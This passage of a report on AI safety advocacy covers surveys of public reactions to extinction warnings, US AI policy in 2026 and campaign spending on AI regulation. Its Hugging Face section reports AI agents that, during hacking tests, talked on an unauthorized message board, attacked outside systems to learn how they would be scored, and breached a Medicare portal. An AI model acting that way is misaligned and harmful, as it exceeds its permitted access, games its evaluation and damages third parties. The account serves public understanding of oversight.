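This third explanation seems the strongest, partly because of a counterexample that Trippenbach and his co-authors raise to their own argument. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although its subject was mass death. They answer that millions of viewers remembered the Second World War, and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, a message about mass death can work when people have something real to compare it with, so fear of death can't be the whole problem.

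All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Its other evidence is search data, in which searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the Raine family's lawsuit was in the news. Search volume follows the news, so it is a poor guide to what people will still care about a year later.

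### Whether extinction messages raise concern

A message can change what people believe even if it doesn't lead them to act. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on this, run in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

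The experiments tested a common complaint about the safety groups, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop.

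Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The extinction headlines made readers modestly more concerned about a risk that still seemed fairly remote, which is consistent with extinction's low score in the trial two years later.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that these experiments leave out institutions. A reader can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a legislative committee with limited hours or a foundation with a limited budget might still neglect one for the other.

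In a smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

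Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 participants did not change their answer. The median rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, but this overstates the change because participants chose among seven ranges and the median moved up only one.

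People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it, though two people are too few to show a trend.

This is some evidence against the theory that people recoil from the subject of extinction, at least when they have an hour to think about it. But the participants had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they arrived with a median estimate of 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was also no comparison group, and some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

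Neither study shows how long the effect lasts. Kestin and Soares questioned people right after the event, and Hoes and Gilardi excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment. Campaigns repeat their message for months, and the repetition might make an unfamiliar danger seem more real or bore people. Trippenbach and colleagues think three years of publicity about extinction have done little to raise concern, but nobody can observe how concerned the public would have been without it.

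### How worried the public is

Campaigners also make an unreliable claim, citing the Seismic Foundation, that concern about loss of control fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and the foundation's announcement mentions no such fall. The interviews took place in June 2025, so the earlier number presumably comes from another survey, which may have asked a different question. In November, *From catastrophic to concrete* drew on the same Seismic survey and described concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60 percent. Without two matching questions, there is no good reason to think that concern halved.

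Pew Research Center (2025) measures change better because it asked Americans the same question over several years. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and by 2025, 50 percent were. But the people who rated AI's risks to society as high worried most often that it would weaken human skills and relationships, not that it would cause extinction. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that positive feelings had also grown a little. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) likewise described Americans' views as mixed.

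Concern also seems to cross party lines. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* compared 16 worries among Americans in October 2025. It found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and that political alignment made no significant difference to overall concern. This suggests that Republican voters were not the main obstacle when the groups looked for Republican allies, although voters who share a worry may still disagree about regulation.

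Survey answers about extinction or an AI uprising vary widely with the format of the question. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name likely causes of extinction without giving them a list. Ipsos had Americans pick their chief worry from a list of disasters that included a third world war and economic collapse. A YouGov poll, as summarized by Longterm Wiki, asked directly about AI and extinction.

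| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, mid-2025, in Longterm Wiki | Are you worried that AI could contribute to human extinction? | 43% worried |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? | 9% named AI; 58% named climate change |
| Ipsos, US, spring 2026 | Which of these disasters is your chief worry? | 2% chose killer robots |

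The 43 percent and 2 percent figures could both be accurate. Many people will agree that AI might end humanity if a pollster suggests it, but very few put a robot uprising ahead of war or economic collapse. A group that quotes only the 43 percent figure to a politician is presenting a concern people express when asked as if it were one of their main worries.

### Support for regulation

Large majorities of the public want AI regulated. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans favored rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In Britain, 72 percent of respondents told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

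In such polls, people don't have to give up much. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave people a harder choice. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of imaginary regulations that put either safety or innovation first, left enforcement to either governments or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

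People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first, roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was too weak to be statistically significant. It was among the strongest in the United States, where the government had built its AI policy around innovation. Left-right ideology made no difference to people's choices.

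Despite the 12-point gap, people still chose regulations that put innovation first about 44 percent of the time, if the two options' shares add up to 100 percent. The examples concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so "safety" did not mean preventing a frontier model from escaping control. Americans also had no clear preference for international regulation, which groups that wanted a worldwide halt would need.

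Leicht had warned the groups in 2025 that such support did not make the issue a priority for voters. He argued that even related fears such as terrorism did not rank high with voters, while opponents could tie their case to things voters already cared about. They could present faster AI development as economic growth, fewer rules as less bureaucracy and the race with China as American strength.

AI may have become a bigger public concern since he wrote. When Seismic asked people in June 2025 to name important problems, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. A year later Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). The firm is not connected to Public First Action, the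 political group that Brad Carson helps lead.

The two surveys can't be used to measure the increase because they covered different countries and asked different questions. People who choose "AI development" from a list may also be thinking of their jobs or their children's homework. Still, the newer result makes Leicht's description of public indifference look dated. *UK Compass*, based partly on a survey of 2,774 British adults, goes further, claiming that views on AI are increasingly shaping how people vote.

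### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found in *Beyond Killer Robots* that people who fear AI do not always want limits on it. The groups that talked about national security had assumed they would. In January 2026 the researchers asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI, ranging from advising humans on non-lethal tasks to using lethal force with no human involved.

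Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. But across the six uses combined, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that some respondents saw military AI as a strategic necessity. People who think AI is dangerous may feel safer if their country has its own.

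This fits the worry that security arguments encourage the race. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had invited that worry when it recommended drones and cyberweapons to the White House. It is only a correlation, though, and nobody in the survey read a campaign message first. People who follow news about war might have stronger views about both the risks of AI and its military uses. To find out whether warnings about AI increase support for AI weapons, researchers would have to show the warnings to some people and not others, as Hoes and Gilardi did with their headlines.

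### From the public to politicians

These message tests measured how ordinary people respond, and legislators may respond quite differently. ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back a statement that mentioned extinction, although that message did the least to make the British public act. A politician in a private meeting can ask questions, hear about the experts who signed and weigh the downsides of signing, while someone who reads a paragraph in an online survey does none of this. The trial is therefore a good reason for petition organizers to avoid talking about extinction, but a much weaker one for lobbyists.

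Public pressure still matters to lobbyists. *From catastrophic to concrete* cites research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. On AI, those were a White House that favored speed and a wealthy industry. A safety group with neither on its side might need public anger, even if its own members worried about something else.

The British results may not show where that anger would come from in America. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, planned experiments in both countries, or a smaller version in one if money was short. The trial in which environmental harm came first covered only Britain. Environmental policy divides American voters by party, so a message about AI's effect on the climate might lose many of the Republicans the groups were trying to win over, though a message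 about a particular data center might not. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed having data centers near their communities.

Leicht had advised against this kind of alliance in early 2025. He warned that joining environmentalists against data centers, or established interests against job losses, would bring tempting victories that harmed the movement later. He expected opponents to blame safety advocates for every unpopular demand their allies made, and Republicans to become even harder to win over. The tests suggest that following his advice would mean giving up some of the subjects most likely to make people act.

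Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that anger about nearer harms will lead to wider rules, such as independent audits and tests before release, but warn that politicians might settle for age limits or content warnings. They tested which message people found the most compelling reason to act, but not whether someone who signed a petition about jobs would also support testing frontier models for loss of control.

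## April to December 2026: Washington turns to oversight of AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of companies a preview of Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It could also work out how to exploit them, which would save hackers a lot of time. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Within weeks the Trump administration was discussing whether to review new frontier models before companies released them. Its officials had mocked this idea when Biden supported it.

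### Mythos and the May agreements

The administration had known about Mythos since February and was worried about critical infrastructure by the time of the preview, according to an official cited in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was especially concerned about banks. In mid-April he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported a fear that hackers would use such models to break into the financial system. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy but took Bessent's concerns seriously and helped reopen communication with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

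Communication had broken down over military contracts. In February Anthropic had insisted that the Pentagon not use its models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted the absurd result that some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get Mythos to more agencies. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

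On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, would do the testing. Days later, CAISI staff had to remove the announcement from the website without being told why, a source told Axios for *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

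The day after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went much further. He wanted companies to release new models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, so his proposal would have amounted to the licensing that the Center for AI Policy had wanted in 2024. Wiles reportedly played down his remarks inside the administration (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026).

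### The canceled signing

The White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an AI executive order on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on planes. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI czar in March, phoned the president that morning. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order "just something doomers wanted".

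The draft would not have required companies to do anything before releasing a model, and one clause ruled out licensing. Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The main difference was in the government's early access to a model, which fell from as much as 90 days to 30. Sacks praised the order for forbidding licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), although the draft he had helped to stop also forbade it.

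The shorter period would leave the government with fewer models to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, with releases evenly spaced, the government would have about six models under review at any time if it kept each for 90 days, and about two if it kept each for 30.

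### What the June order requires

AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order, which mostly instructs the government to improve its own computer defenses. For example, it gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

The review of new models is the important part for AI companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide how good a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as banks or utilities. The government helps choose these partners, who can then repair their systems before hackers get the model.

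Every step is voluntary for the developer. If the NSA finds that a model is alarmingly good at hacking into power stations, it can warn the company and ask for a delay, but the order gives it no power to stop the release. The order also does not penalize a company that never submits its model.

The government could still use other powers. That same month it temporarily barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the episode "chaotic". Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned after the canceled signing that without settled rules the government would improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

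The order does not cover loss of control. A model qualifies for review because of its "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that deceived its developers but lacked those capabilities would not qualify. The order's criminal provisions apply to anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, so they would not cover a break-in that no person intended.

### The security memorandum

On June 5 Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), about the AI that the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other security agencies use themselves. It explicitly requires the agencies to ensure that their systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to prioritize research that would help them do so.

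The memorandum's definitions closely resemble those in AI safety papers. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The memorandum also requires agencies to respond to technical malfunctions as well as attacks. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy had worried that a shift from safety to security would leave out such malfunctions.

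But the memorandum devotes more space to the control that companies have over the systems they supply. Agencies must prevent any company from disabling or secretly changing a system that troops depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. After the quarrel with Anthropic, the administration evidently feared losing control of AI to its suppliers. These requirements also affect companies only through their business with the government, so a developer that sold nothing to the security agencies could ignore them.

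Readers disagreed about the memorandum's direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, emphasized its testing requirements and saw a new willingness to impose restraints, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift toward fast adoption. The second reading better fits the main purpose of the memorandum, which orders agencies to obtain the most advanced models without delay. Klare is right that officials wanted to test those models, but the tests are meant to make rapid adoption possible.

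Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* concluded that the June order's policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than "broader AI safety concerns". That is accurate for the order, which also gave no role to CAISI, the government's main center for testing models, although officials had to consult the head of CAISI's parent agency. The memorandum is a partial exception because it requires control over AI, but only for the government's own systems.

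### Why the administration changed course

AI models' hacking ability best explains why Washington turned to oversight between April and June. Bessent's alarm, Hassett's proposal and the order were all about AI that could find flaws in software. Casey Newton's Platformer column attributed the reversal to Mythos alone. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but people with no such connection agreed about the threat. Sacks, who opposed restraints on American companies, expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking abilities within six months, but he wanted to strengthen American computer systems instead of reviewing American models.

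Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, too, mainly credited AI's growing capabilities when he told The New York Times that "the political winds have shifted in our direction." Klare dates the remark to February, two months before the Mythos preview. Steinhauser's explanation is telling because an advocate has every reason to credit his own side's work instead.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the summer's best-known incident cannot explain the June policies. Klare lists "rogue behavior" by advanced models among the reasons for the change. Researchers had seen such behavior in tests before June, so it may have had some influence, but the order set its threshold by hacking ability and shows little sign of that influence.

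The May letters to Trump from Americans for Responsible Innovation and Humans First also came too late to start the process, because White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans by the end of April. The letters may have helped save the plan after the canceled signing.

Public opinion probably gave the White House a reason to act. Axios described Trump in May as balancing light regulation against growing hostility to AI, including among Republicans. But people worried about jobs, children and data centers, none of which the June order addressed. Officials may also have wanted something to trade. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) cited sources who suggested that orders on safety might help win votes in Congress for a national AI framework.

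Safety groups had also prepared by defending CAISI when it was in danger. Görgen reports that the center had nominally carried out 40 evaluations of unreleased models. Without it, the Commerce Department could hardly have offered to test three companies' models at a few weeks' notice. But companies had lobbied for the center too, and the White House left it out of the June order.

The earlier proposal that most resembled the voluntary review came from outside the safety groups. Frazier and Rozenshtein likened the review to a "kick the tires" period that Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, a Republican insider and former AI adviser in Trump's White House. The officials who pushed hardest for the order, Bessent, Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, hadn't come from safety groups either.

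Anthropic probably did more than any safety group to bring the issue to these officials' attention. It had built the model that worried them, and its chief executive could explain the danger to Bessent and Wiles in person. Its lobbying spending had also risen from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. If opponents were right that "doomers" wanted the order, that support nearly defeated it.

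### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, which should have been isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, the nonprofit that had described AI with hidden malign goals to the White House in 2025, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

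Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A review under the June order might have shown beforehand that they were capable of it, but a test of hacking ability does not show whether a model will hack without being asked. The break-in was therefore much closer to loss of control than to the misuse officials had been preparing for, although the agents were trying to get a good score rather than gain power.

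By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 instances of misbehavior by its agents, Fortune reported, most of them from May or June. One agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and Australia's government did not find out until September. Anthropic also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

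These incidents gave the safety groups an answer to Ted Lieu, who had asked advocates in 2024 what specific harm a law would prevent. They could now point to a real company and victim, and to a system that had acted without instructions. But the damage was far smaller than the catastrophes the groups had warned about, so the incidents were stronger evidence that developers could lose control of an AI than that this would lead to human extinction.

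### The White House accord

The day the Times story appeared, executives from the leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations but contains no legal penalties.

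Some of the pact's wording addresses loss of control more directly than anything in the June order. The companies promised to use independent auditors to check whether their systems work as intended. They would also try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. That phrase describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, and is the best evidence that the summer's incidents changed what the White House was willing to discuss.

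The public was also uneasy about AI, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The incidents had probably added to that worry, so their influence is hard to separate from that of public opinion. Trump wanted a visible agreement before the election partly because of public opinion, and the incidents are why the agreement dealt with AI that hacks without being told to.

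Safety groups had spent years asking for outside audits, and Illinois had made them mandatory for large frontier developers that July. The accord included outside audits but did not make them mandatory. Vice President Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

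### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired it, and three other officials helped lead it. One of them, Scott Kupor, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had lobbied against strict AI rules. None of the four had come from an AI safety group.

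The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk. Two, cybersecurity and biosecurity, had already appeared in the Action Plan. The third was "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

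The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, would build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). California's SB 53 already required large developers to report critical incidents.

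| Date in 2026 | Measure | Obligations for AI companies | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order | None before release; they may offer early access | Not covered |
| June 5 | Security memorandum | Only through government contracts | Covered for systems that security agencies use |
| September 29 | White House accord | A voluntary pledge by six companies | Partly covered, through unintended hacking |
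| October 15 | First meeting of the Super Intelligence Force | No new rules; a reporting system to come | One subject of a commissioned report |

The October commission changed part of what Axios had found in June. Control of AI models was now a subject of federal policy for the whole industry, not only for the government's own systems. But officials had not explained what "model control" meant. If the science advisers use the memorandum's definition of controllability, they will have to study whether developers can monitor and correct their models. They could also take "model control" to mean controlling who gets access to a model, which had been the White House's main concern about Mythos.

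The choice of advisers gives safety groups some reason to be skeptical. In May, Sacks was co-chairing the council that would write the report, and he had helped to derail an order far milder than most safety groups wanted. The White House said the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting. In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) writes that Clayton might instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory body.

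### Extinction in ordinary politics

Public debate had moved further than federal policy. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention afterward. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk.

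Coxon and Hubinger had an advantage over outside campaigners because their jobs had let them see how a leading company worked. They could therefore speak with more authority about the company's conduct than about the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. Their warnings also came after months of news about AI agents that had attacked outside systems. Nate Soares had argued in 2025 that people would take extinction seriously if advocates stopped sounding embarrassed about it. By the autumn of 2026, advocates could also point to the insiders' warnings and the attacks, so we can't tell from the new attention how much their tone mattered.

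Anthropic warned in the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported from Reuters. Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic considered these risks. But it presented the safety groups' central claim to potential investors.

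In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He called the issue "the existential crisis of our time", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). El-Sayed was campaigning in a competitive state on one of the main demands of Soares's book. In 2025 Soares had found that no member of Congress would publicly praise the book. El-Sayed also warned that people might soon be unable to act at all, which is much closer to what safety groups mean by "existential" than to the looser sense of "very serious".

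The interest was bipartisan. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. In March 2025, the Future of Life Institute had asked the White House to mandate off-switches. That request failed, but members of Congress were now at least using similar language.

The safety groups' language seems to have changed less than that of the people around them. MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had warned of losing control of AI throughout. The Center for AI Safety reported warnings of extinction in its newsletter, but it had avoided the word "extinction" mainly when addressing officials. The most prominent new warnings came from company researchers and a politician, and would have sounded more predictable coming from a safety group.

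In late November, after the midterms, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. That month Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". In March 2025, when the administration was talking mainly about winning, MIRI had asked the White House to coordinate with China.

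At the beginning of December, the federal government still had no general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The Super Intelligence Force had until mid-February 2027 to decide what to recommend.

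## 2026: campaign money and the bet on Republican candidates

Only Congress could give the government that power by law, and Americans elected a new Congress in November 2026. Safety groups had lobbied legislators for years, and some of their allies now had enough money to influence who was elected. These allies spent part of it on Republican candidates.

### The Public First network

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI, CNN reported. Carson already led Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Stewart lobbied for the AI Policy Network. Their network centered on Public First Action, a nonprofit that could campaign on issues without naming its donors. It was tied to three PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised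 $80 million* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supported Republicans, and Public First PAC was bipartisan. A conservative candidate could therefore accept help from a PAC that had a conservative name and did not support Democrats.

Public First was a response to Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, which wanted light regulation and a single federal law to override the states. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the network's method to Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a huge fund before the 2024 elections and used it to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward those who didn't, which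 also showed other politicians what they could face.

Anthropic, the best-known donor on the other side, gave Public First Action $40 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that the group could not use the money on elections, but the group could still use it to cover other costs and pass more of its remaining donations to super PACs. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

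Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as part of the same problem. It counts Anthropic's gifts among more than $180 million that a very small group of AI companies, executives and investors put into politics before the midterms. All of them had a financial interest in how the government would regulate AI. Anthropic wanted more regulation than its rivals did, but the rules it had supported in California mostly required what it already did. The safety groups' strongest presence in electoral politics therefore relied heavily on a company they wanted the government to supervise.

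### What the Republican campaigns were about

Defending Our Values began with politically safe arguments. In February 2026 it ran advertisements for Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator who wanted to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The same report links Marsha Blackburn, the network's other early Republican favorite, to her Kids Online Safety Act and a bill to put Trump's national AI framework into law. China and child safety had been the movement's two most useful subjects with Republicans in 2025, and a voter could care about either without having heard of loss of control.

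In July, Public First Action announced the largest effort, a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*). According to the Washington Examiner, the project started with more than $7 million in advertising featuring four Republicans who had backed guardrails: Representative Byron Donalds of Florida and Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida.

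Hawley had criticized AI companies over children, jobs and personal data, while Cotton was best known for his hard line on China. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so the project can't have been only about winning seats. It was also a way to tell other Republicans that they could support rules on AI and remain in good standing with conservatives.

Donalds was the strangest choice. In February, Leading the Future was putting $5 million behind his campaign for governor of Florida, and five months later its main opponent was praising him too. Perhaps he agreed with each network about something, since both favored a federal law of some kind, or perhaps both wanted to be on good terms with a rising politician. Either way, his place in the project is weak evidence of what he would require of a company with a dangerous model.

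Some of the other Republicans the network supported said little about AI in public. Alex Mealer, a House candidate in Texas, promised "American Dominance in Critical Technology" on her website, a phrase that would also fit Leading the Future's messaging. Irwin reports in *What the first AI elections tell us* that a Public First representative told Transformer that Mealer and another Republican the group supported had expressed "strong views" on AI in private.

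In 2025 the groups had given Republicans new reasons to regulate AI, but the candidates the network supported in 2026 gave the public almost none. Supporting them may be a sensible way to gain allies in Congress, but their elections can't show whether voters accept the case for AI safety. Mealer and her fellow Texan Carlos De La Cruz both won Republican nominations, which shows at most that the network's support did not put off primary voters.

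### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in June. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to keep him out of Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

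The industry had stopped its target, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for his network and a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby, because it had shown how much money the lobby could raise. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that Leading the Future had been a "genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race but had little power to intimidate anyone by the end.

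Both men had reason to describe a loss favorably, but their argument is plausible. Fairshake relies on fear, and a legislator who saw Bores get about $15 million in help would know that proposing AI rules did not mean facing the industry alone. The same legislator might also avoid the subject to keep from attracting either network's attention.

### Campaigns to defeat candidates

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, won fewer allies. Guardrails Alliance got its money from tech workers and teachers' unions. One of Tomorrow Together's leaders was Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage calls the groups "AI populists" and distinguishes them from the safety movement because they thought the main problem was who controlled AI. They wanted to embarrass any candidate who took the industry's money and to make Democrats the party that stood up to AI companies.

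In the general election, the groups concentrated on defeating candidates. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). It also opposed four House Republicans. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates, including Husted and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California.

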